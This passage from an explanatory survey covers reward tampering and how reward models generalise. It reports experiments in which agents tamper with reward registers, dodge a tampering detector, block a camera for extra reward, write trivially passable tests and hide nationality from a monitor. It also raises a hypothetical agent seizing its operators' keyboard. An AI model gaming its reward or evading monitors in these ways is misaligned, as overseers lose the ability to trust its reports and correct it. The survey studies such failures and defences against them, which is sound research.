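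- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each answer's score. It trains the function that produces this estimate on a single set of maths problems.

Uncertainty estimates have to generalise too. Conformal prediction's guarantee, for example, normally applies to cases that resemble the held-back ones. If the held-back cases all come from the ground floor, the error margin may be far too narrow for the attic.

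### Choosing at random among good options

An agent can also protect itself by not always choosing the state with the highest estimated reward. Everitt and colleagues analyse a quantilising agent, which explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. They keep the assumptions under which the Bayesian agent failed: at most $q$ states are corrupt, high true rewards are common, and the agent can reach any state and remain in it.

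Suppose there are 10,000 states, at most 10 are corrupt, and $\delta$ is 0.968. By assumption, at least 3.2 percent of states, or about 316, have a reward of at least $\delta$. In the worst case, 10 of the 316 are corrupt and truly worth 0. The agent then has about a 97 percent chance of picking a state with a true reward of at least 0.968, so it earns at least 0.94 per step on average. Its regret is at most about 0.06.

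Raising $\delta$ gives the agent better states to choose from, but also fewer, so the corrupt ones make up a larger share. Theorem 23 uses the threshold that balances these effects, $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The average regret per step is then at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

This is 0.19 if 1 percent of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10 percent are. In the earlier example of six rooms, two of which may be corrupt, it is 0.82, hardly better than the Bayesian agent's 5/6. Quantilisation therefore works well only if good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

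That assumption is hard to justify far from the predictor's training data, where it tends to make the same mistake about many similar states. A predictor that can't detect dirt in the dark overrates every dirty room with the lights off. If the robot can reach more of these rooms than clean ones, a random choice will usually lead it to a dirty room.

Other kinds of randomness may not help at all. Suppose one door leads to a kitchen with a true reward of 0.9 and 99 doors lead to the corrupt shower, whose observed reward is 1. An agent that occasionally tries a random door will almost always end up in the shower. A quantilising agent chooses between the two rooms instead of the 100 doors, so it has an even chance of choosing the kitchen and a regret of 0.45.

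Everitt and colleagues tested these agents on the small grid where Q-learning got stuck on a corrupt tile worth 0. The grid had 25 tiles, including one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Softmax Q-learning chooses actions at random but favours those with high estimated value.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
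|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The quantilising agent usually did much better, but its results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.45. It chooses only once, so an agent that happens to choose the corrupt tile stays there forever.

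The results with one goal tile are puzzling. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and include the goal tile and the corrupt tile, so by definition each agent should average about 0.45. Instead, the agents with higher thresholds ended up mostly on the corrupt tile. The grids also don't meet the theorem's assumption that high rewards are common. At a threshold of 0.8, the theorem requires at least five of the 25 tiles to have a true reward that high, but at most four did.

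In most environments, an agent can't earn high rewards by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues extend the method to whole policies. The extended agent favours policies that collect reward from many states, because a few corrupt states then do less damage. The guarantee is much weaker if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states. The agent also has to evaluate every policy that bases its actions only on the current state, so Everitt and colleagues call it unsuitable for practical use.

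*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general argument for limiting optimisation. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward function causes a catastrophe unless the function contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward function. A suitably constrained agent can use the same imperfect function to improve on the present state. But an agent may not keep such constraints. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a quantilising agent has no special reason to keep choosing at random when it improves itself or builds new agents.

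### Asking what would change the plan

On the map with red terrain, the robot could ask the designer whether to take the short route. If she answers correctly, it takes the detour if the terrain is lava and the short route otherwise, for an average reward of $(2 + 6 + 26)/3$, or about 11.3. Without asking, its best expected reward is 6, so her answer is worth about 5.3. The answer wouldn't distinguish gravel from gold, but the robot would cross either one anyway. A question about grass would be worth nothing here, because neither route crosses any.

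Learning which option is best may not be enough when the options change. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) describe a traveller who adjusts her flight-booking assistant's reward function until it picks the flight she wants, a daytime non-stop for \$7. She forgets to penalise night flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one, and on its next search it books a night flight. Inverse reward design wouldn't have prevented this, because her reward function shows only that the \$7 flight was the best of the original options. In the active version, the assistant also asks her to choose between two reward functions that would select worse flights, one at night for \$6 and one in the daytime for \$8. She chooses the second, and the assistant infers that she dislikes night flights.

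Mindermann and colleagues choose the question with the highest expected information gain,

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r^*)\big],$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and $r^*$ is the true reward. If the assistant considers both answers equally likely, the first term is 1 bit. If the traveller is sure of her preference, the second term is 0, and her answer provides 1 bit. If she would toss a coin whatever her true reward, both terms are 1 and the question is useless. With simulated users, these questions led to better choices in new environments than random questions or ordinary inverse reward design.

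Some of this information may not affect what the agent does, since different reward functions can share a best policy, as *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) notes. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore asks only questions that help to choose between the policies that could still be best. In its introductory example, this takes two questions instead of four. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the feedback that would, in the worst case, leave the least uncertainty relevant to the task.

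If the robot always believes the designer, and she is wrong with probability $p$ whatever the red terrain is, its average reward is about $11.3 - 14.7p$. Once $p$ exceeds 36 percent, it would do better on average not to ask. Asking again helps only if her mistakes are independent. A robot that starts with even odds and expects nine answers in ten to be right will reach odds of 729 to 1 after three identical answers. But if she misread the same blurry photograph each time, the three answers give the robot no more evidence than one.

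If nobody answers, the robot has to act on what it knows. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) proposes that an agent expecting to learn more about the reward should keep its ability to optimise any of the candidate reward functions later. A robot that can't find out whether its owner wants some old letters could put them in a box instead of shredding them. This doesn't help when a pan has caught fire, because waiting can also cause irreversible damage.

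### Whether a cautious agent can do anything new

A serious objection to this caution is that it makes an agent useless in situations very unlike its data, which is where Everitt and Hutter hoped decoupled data would help. Some candidate reward function will almost always rate entering the attic as a disaster, so a robot that plans for the worst never goes upstairs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expect follow-up questions to be the key to solving this problem.

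Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, cite an earlier experimental finding that extreme pessimism does more harm than good. Their own agent plans only for the worst case that is reasonably likely. It ranks world-models, which predict observations and rewards, by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a fixed level $\beta$. It then chooses the policy whose worst case across those models is best. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in inverse reward design.) Suppose the robot gives gravel a probability of 60 percent, gold 37 percent and lava 3 percent. It ignores lava and crosses the red squares if $\beta$ is 95 percent, but takes lava into account and goes round them if $\beta$ is 98 percent.

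The agent also has a mentor, which is a person or a policy known to be safe, that can act in its place. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate the reward the mentor would get. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the mentor acts. The mentor can enter the attic first while the agent learns from the results.

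Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it chooses heads more than half the time.

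Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened, such as the robot setting the house on fire, provided that detecting the event doesn't take too much computation. For every such event, there is a world-model that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value $c$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always includes the disastrous model when it calculates the worst case. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. The agent is protected because it can't rule out the disastrous model, although indistinguishable hypotheses also make the Bayesian agent fail in Theorem 16.

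If $w$ is the initial probability of the true model, the agent will never be the first to cause the event with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

With $w = 0.01$ and $c = 0.001$, a 99 percent guarantee requires $\beta$ to be 99.99999 percent. A long initial period in which the mentor chooses every action can raise $w$ and so lower the required $\beta$.

This answers only part of the objection. The theorem also applies to good events that have never happened, so a very pessimistic agent may leave those to the mentor too. It would learn to act well in the attic mainly by watching the mentor there, with little extrapolation. The protection also depends on the mentor not causing the disaster. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and computing its policy is feasible only for very simple sets of world-models.

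The theorems also concern the agent's observed rewards, which may be corrupt. Cohen and Hutter suggest informally that pessimism could help here too. Suppose the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on the number they type at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would value seizing it no more highly than the satisfaction model predicts, and the operators would presumably be unhappy about it. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled this, and they recommend demanding more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

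## What have experiments with reinforcement-learning agents found?

Cohen and Hutter's agent needs too much computation to run in any but the simplest worlds. Agents built from neural networks need little enough to be tested, though few of the guarantees apply to them. Since 2019, several groups have run experiments with such agents, most of which test only one of the properties that people mean by "decoupled". For example, an agent that does not falsify its data may still be unable to judge the attic.

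### A reward signal made of blocks

In most simulated environments, an agent can't interfere with its reward, because the reward arrives through a channel outside the simulated world. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of 3D environments without that channel. All feedback reaches the agent through "registers", physical objects in the same rooms as the agent.

The usual register is a pair of blocks, and the agent reads the distance between them along one axis. To send a reward of 3, the program puts the second block three units from where the first block originally stood. If the agent pushes the second block, its reading is wrong until the program next moves that block, but if it pushes the first block, every later reading is wrong too, because the program keeps measuring from the first block's original position.

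Kumar and colleagues measure tampering as the gap between the number the program wrote and the number the agent read. They concede that this measure can't distinguish an agent that acts to produce a false reading from one that bumps into a block on its way to something else. They therefore recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, a 2020 companion paper by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, uses these blocks to test a method for preventing tampering. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's score for an action that already includes its long-term consequences, so it can favour the action with the highest approval now without planning ahead. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first, asks the supervisor to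 score the second, and uses that score to adjust only the second action's probability.

Suppose a robot can either clean the study or press a button that adds 10 to the next score it receives. Its owner's true approval is 1 for cleaning and 0 for pressing the button. The robot currently does each half the time. The table shows the average score it receives for each action.

| Action the robot asks about | Robot asks about the action it takes | Robot asks about an independent action |
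|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Pressing the button | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In the second column, the robot gets the bonus only when it asks about the button, so it learns to press the button. In the third, the robot presses the button half the time whatever it asks about, so both actions gain 5 on average and cleaning still scores 1 higher.

The same cancellation appears in the mathematics. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the true approval, and $c$ the amount that the action it actually takes adds to the feedback. A policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the average direction

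$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last term splits into two factors because the agent draws its two actions independently. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so increases in some are cancelled by decreases in others. On average, the agent therefore learns as if nobody had falsified anything. Any single update can still be far off, and a large bonus makes learning noisier.

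The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own scores. Suppose pressing the button added 10 only to the feedback on questions about the button. If the robot pressed it half the time, that feedback would average 5, compared with 1 for cleaning, and the robot would learn to press it. If the robot pressed it only 5 percent of the time, the average would be 0.5 and the robot would learn to clean. They suspect that the method still works when such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it. Independent draws also don't correct an owner who overrates mopping with bleach, because she makes the same mistake every time she is asked about it.

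In the main experiment, small apples were worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor, and taking the large apple ended the episode. A neural network, rather than a human, provided the approval. It had already learned the task from true rewards in a version without registers. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

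| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

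The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate is roughly how often tampering happens by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate. The results are averages of only two training runs, but for every agent except the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the tampering rate differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs.

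Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when switching from rewards to approval cut tampering from 78 percent to 26 or 18 percent. An agent that learned from approval feedback on its own actions went after the apples and tampered only when its path took it close to a block. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of approval, because the network that supplied it could already solve the task. Decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering.

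The Q-learning version needs an extra correction because the more often it asks about an action, the more often it updates its estimate for that action. Without the correction, it tampered in 19 percent of episodes. With the correction, it still tampered twice as often as the agent with secure rewards, possibly because the correction works less well with neural networks.

The tampering detector was a network trained on labelled examples. When the researchers tested it on an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before, it caught every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering and ended the episode whenever the detector put the probability of tampering above 50 percent. This agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. The behaviour the detector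 missed was rare in the test data but easy for an optimising agent to find.

This is good evidence that an agent can generate its own questions without benefiting from false answers. It provides little evidence that a reward predictor can infer utilities far from its training data, because every question is about the state the agent is already in. In the 2017 model of Everitt and colleagues, reports could concern any state. Asking about the current state gives good coverage of the places the agent goes, but the agent never has to judge a room it hasn't entered.

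### Short-sighted agents and far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the approval half of this idea. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". A MONA agent chooses

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_\pi \big(r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. An ordinary agent would add all the rewards it expects later. The MONA agent leaves them out, so it has no incentive to set up a trick that pays off in a later step. It does still have an incentive to influence the overseer's rating of the present step.

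One of the three settings in the MONA experiments is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box that falls into the hole earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box falling. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can collect both rewards. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps, it earns 0.9 in total, while blocking the camera and pushing in both earns 1.7 if it takes 30 steps. An ordinary agent therefore learns to block the camera. A MONA agent gets neither immediate reward nor approval for pushing a box in front of the camera, so it pushes a single box into the hole.

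The approval in this grid came from a policy that behaved as intended, and Farquhar and colleagues added noise to make it less accurate. With very noisy approval, a completely short-sighted agent often failed the task. Letting it plan a few steps ahead made up for this, and even at high noise, at least one planning horizon let it do well without blocking the camera.

The other two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, in tasks with two steps. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. For example, if the problem is to recognise prime numbers and every test uses a prime, code that always answers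 "yes" will pass. Over ten training runs, the ordinary agent got higher observed scores than the MONA agent but did worse on high-quality tests that it never saw. Both agents were scored in the same way at each step, and they differed only in whether the score for the code affected how the model learned to write tests.

In the second language-model task, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its performance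 fell sharply. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the results hardly changed. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. For the programming task, they had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn.

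MONA removes the benefit of multi-step tricks but not of single-step ones. The approval agents in REALab were also short-sighted, and they still picked up any block within reach. Decoupled approval can remove that remaining benefit by asking about an action chosen independently of the one taken, provided that the corruption doesn't depend on the question. Neither method helps if the overseer sincerely approves of a bad action.

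Farquhar and colleagues also tried a form of approval that they consider related to decoupled approval. After each summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result of that decision served as approval. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy detected it. They conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer beforehand, never on its outcome. This result doesn't undermine the REALab results, because the approval there came from a network trained on true rewards, whereas the loan decisions were scored on data that favoured using nationality.

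An overseer's forecast is a kind of decoupled data, since it concerns events that haven't happened. But in MONA the overseer has to extrapolate, and the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the program AlphaGo's game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move. The method deals with very unfamiliar situations mainly by giving the agent no reason to enter them. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

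### Judging behaviour that never happened

Designers can also show people simulations of unfamiliar situations. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST, which learns a model of the environment, then uses the model to generate sequences of events for a person to label.

They illustrate the purpose with the example of a runaway train. One person wants as few deaths as possible, and another would never divert a train towards anybody. The two agree whenever the other track is empty or has more people on it than the track ahead. To find out whose values it is learning, the program has to ask about a case with several people ahead and one on the other track. Ordinary driving would almost never produce such a case.

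The program looks for a sequence $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the sequence according to the learned model and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be. $J$ measures how useful a label would be, and it takes four forms. The program looks for sequences on which several reward predictors disagree, for those with the highest and the lowest predicted reward, and for those least like anything already labelled. Sequences with high predicted reward are especially useful because they expose the mistakes an agent would exploit, before any agent has acted on them.

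In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in a square while avoiding a trap in the upper right. It started in the lower left corner during training, where it rarely met the trap, and in the upper right during the test. Predictors trained only on what happened in the training environment recognised none of the unsafe positions, and agents using them failed 75 percent of the time. The predictor trained on invented sequences recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

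The predictor extrapolated wrongly to the part of the square far from its training data. It had learned from a few demonstrations that moving up and to the right led to the goal, so it assigned the highest rewards to the far corner, beyond the goal. The program then requested a label for that corner, and the simulated user labelled it neutral. Later labels showed where the trap was. The predictor succeeded because the added data covered the places where it had been wrong.

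An experiment with handwritten digits supports the same conclusion. The agent's training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and its test environment only 0 to 4, so training alone could not teach it which images people call a 3. ReQueST did well because its image generator had learned from all ten digits, so it could generate a 3 and request feedback on it. Similarly, in the square, the researchers wrote the model of movement themselves and let the program request feedback on any position, even though the agent could move only a hundredth of the square's width at each step.

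Unrealistic questions were essential in the square, but in a car-racing game the best results came from sequences that were possible according to the learned model. In the square and with the digits, ReQueST did better than learning from real behaviour only when the test environment differed from the training environment, and it sometimes did worse when they were the same. In the car-racing game it did better even though the two environments were the same, mostly because real driving gave less varied data and rarely went off the road. All the users were programs with access to the true reward, so these results don't show whether people can judge invented events.

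Three years later, in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with human contractors. An agent had to eat three apples in an arena, one of them behind a gate. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that a network could learn to predict what the agent would see. Judging the clips this network generated took only 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve rating how good each moment was, from −1 to 1. The first 500 clips came from simulated random actions, and another 200 were ones to which the reward predictor gave especially high or low rewards.

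In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary agent ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. ReQueST training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and all of them happened while contractors were exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every exploration that included a fall and collected new judgments, the finished agent was about as safe as before.

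The agent could therefore learn to avoid falling without any data about a fall. It didn't have to extrapolate far, because the contractors gave negative rewards near the edge, and an agent that stays away from the edge never has to evaluate anything beyond it. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such border region. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go.

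Rahtz and colleagues also used REALab's blocks. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which fixed its reward at a high value for the rest of the episode, and it barely ate any apples. ReQueST was the only method that managed the task. It learned from judgments of imagined contact with the blocks, and this contact couldn't move the real ones. The protection still requires people to recognise tampering, which the researchers doubt will always be possible with more advanced systems.

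Performance stopped improving after about 250 curves, so the amount of reward data was not the main constraint. The model of the environment kept improving with more exploration. The form of the judgments mattered a great deal. With simple labels of "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about ten of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten. For the agent trained on curves, the contractors rewarded closeness to an apple. The best policy would have been to stand beside one forever, so the researchers added a hand-written bonus for eating it.

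### Situations whose reward the agent never sees

In the ReQueST experiments, somebody could always label the unfamiliar place. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tests the harder case, in which nobody does, with a simulated robot that waters plants on a 10-by-10 grid. The robot receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor.

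In a preliminary experiment, the robot could see its reward at any step by taking a penalty of 0.2. A robot with a reward predictor soon learned to water the plants without looking at its reward. One that treated every unseen reward as zero kept looking at every step, and one that ignored steps with unseen rewards looked whenever it watered. The grid has more than $10^{18}$ possible states, so the predictor had to be a neural network rather than a table.

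The main experiment let the robot see rewards only in the left half of the room. No observation could rule out that watering plants in the right half was harmful, so the problem is unsolvable in the formal theory. An agent that assumed the worst about every unseen reward would stay out of the right half. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* develops such a cautious agent, which learned faster than earlier methods on more than four dozen benchmarks. The robot with the neural network instead risked doing harm by watering the plants in both halves, and over ten runs it earned almost as much reward on the right as on the left.

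This success depended largely on how the robot sees the room. Its view is centred on itself, so a plant on the right looks the same as a plant on the left apart from the surrounding walls. The predictor also isn't told whether the reward is visible. The designers' choice of inputs therefore favoured the assumption that plants need the same care everywhere, which happened to be true. All of the data was coupled, since the robot received each reward for what it was doing at the time. Decoupled data is therefore not necessary for extrapolation, and it doesn't guarantee extrapolation either.

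The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one carries a penalty of 1 that the robot never observes. The robot watered the cacti about as often as it watered the plants, although the two look different in its input, which describes each kind of object with three digits: 110 for a plant, 011 for a cactus and 000 for bare floor.

To see roughly what went wrong, suppose the predicted reward for watering is −0.2 plus a weight for each digit that is 1. The reward of 1 for a dry plant means the first two weights add up to 1.2, and the data contains nothing about the third. The weights that fit with the smallest sum of squares are 0.6, 0.6 and 0. With these weights, the predicted reward for watering a cactus is 0.4, so watering it looks worthwhile.

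In the last experiment, the left half contained cacti as well as plants, and the right half also had new plants with digits the robot had never seen. The smallest weights that fit are now about 1.07, 0.13 and −0.93. The table compares the resulting estimates with what the robot did. The last two columns show how often two more cautious robots watered each plant, as a multiple of the first robot's rate.

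| Plant in the right half | Estimate from the weighted sum | Waterings per episode | Cautious robot (5 of 10) | Very cautious robot (1 of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plant, 110 | 1.00 | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| New plant, 100 | 0.87 | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| New plant, 111 | 0.07 | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| New plant, 010 | −0.07 | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |
| New plant, 101 | −0.07 | 0 | Never watered | Never watered |
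| New plant, 001 | −1.13 | 0 | Never watered | Never watered |

The pattern is similar for a neural network, even though a neural network isn't a weighted sum. The robot watered the 100 plant about as often as an ordinary plant, probably because its digits are the exact opposite of a cactus's. The 95 percent confidence interval for that figure is 0.81 to 8.02 even with 30 runs, so individual runs must have differed a great deal. The robot had no data on any of the new plants, and its behaviour towards them depended on which digits they happened to share with things it had data on.

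The cautious robots used 500 predictors, all trained on the left half from different random starting points. To plan, they repeatedly drew ten predictors and optimised either the average of the five lowest predictions or the lowest one. Suppose seven of the ten predict 0.9 for watering a new plant and three predict −0.5. A robot that uses the average of all ten (0.48) would water the plant. One that uses the average of the lowest five (0.06) would give watering little value, and one that uses the lowest (−0.5) would leave the plant alone.

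Both cautious robots watered the 100 plant about a fifth as often as the first robot did, and they watered ordinary plants slightly more. The very cautious robot behaved much like the fairly cautious one. This test was easier than the one with unseen cacti, because the predictors' training data now included cases where watering did harm. Watering the 100 plant less often was not necessarily correct. If it needs as much water as an ordinary plant, the cautious robots let it dry out.

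## Do the reward models used for language models generalise beyond their data?

The watering robot could tell plants apart only by three digits, so it had little basis for judging a cactus. Reward models for language models start with much more information, because developers build them from networks already trained on huge amounts of human writing. In tests from 2025 and 2026, these reward models transferred fairly well to new prompts and to answers from unfamiliar models, but poorly to some unfamiliar tasks. They also kept rewarding features of style that merely tend to accompany good answers.

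### Learning a reward from comparisons

Suppose someone asks a language model how to get red wine out of a wool rug, and the developers collect two answers. A person, or another model, picks the better one. The reward model is itself a language model, with an added output layer that gives each answer a single number. Training adjusts the network until these numbers predict the choices. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard formula, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that the evaluator prefers $y_1$ is

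$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

If the reward model gives 1.2 to "blot it with cold water" and 0.2 to "scrub it with hot water", it predicts that people will prefer blotting 73 percent of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the person chooses blotting and 1.31 if she chooses scrubbing. If nine people in ten choose blotting, the average penalty is lowest when the gap between the two scores is about 2.2.

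The reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the predictions. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore can't determine whether a good answer about rugs is worth more than a good answer about tax. This does no harm if the language model only has to choose among answers to a given prompt, but it would matter for an agent that chooses its own tasks.

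The developers can then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Alternatively, they can use the reward model to pick the best of several drafts.

### In what sense the data is decoupled

People can compare answers from different sources, and developers can also supply general principles or rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer). These sources differ in all three properties that "decoupled" can refer to.

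| Source | What each piece of data is about | Can the model in training influence it? | Does it determine the value of other answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of other models' answers | Answers the model in training didn't write | No | Only with assumptions about how answers resemble one another |
| Comparisons of the current model's answers | Answers it wrote recently | Yes, by writing answers that win comparisons without being better | The same, but the data leaves out fewer of the answers it is likely to write |
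| Principles and rubrics | Whole classes of answers, including ones nobody has written | No, if people write them in advance | Only where the wording is clear and whoever applies it reads it correctly |

Principles come closest to the owner's remark about vacuuming in the nursery. But a rule such as "don't flatter the user" doesn't contain a score for any particular answer, so someone has to apply it, and developers often use another language model for this. The reward model then learns from that model's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

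### Pretraining as learning from stories

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in text, resembles the learning from stories that Everitt and colleagues favoured, but on a much larger scale. Novels, advice columns and forum arguments describe situations that no evaluator will ever compare, such as a ruined heirloom or a woken baby.

Reward models that learn from the same comparisons can differ in ability because they start from different language models. Malik and colleagues found that, for some subjects, the starting model mattered far more than the choice of comparisons. In maths, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B beat those built on Llama 3.1 70B, which is ten times as large. The extra ability must have come from earlier training, because the comparisons were the same.

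Pretraining resembles learning from stories, but the agent in the 2017 theorem receives reports of how good each state is, whereas pretraining only teaches a network which words are likely. The network scores as highly for predicting a villain's cruelty well as for predicting a nurse's kindness well. It may learn what people call cruel without learning to give cruelty a low reward. In terms of the weighted-sum example, pretraining supplies the features, but the comparisons still have to supply the weights.

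A large amount of text may come from only a few independent sources. For example, a thousand web pages may have copied their advice about bleach from the same manual.

### New prompts, new writers and new tasks

RewardBench 2, a benchmark introduced by Malik and colleagues in June 2025, tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. About 70 percent are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In most of the test, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The "precise instructions" category covers requests such as answering without the letter "u", and "focus" covers staying on topic. "Ties" uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks whether the model scores all of them above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one. The table shows scores for two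 dedicated reward models and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge.

| | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 76.5 |

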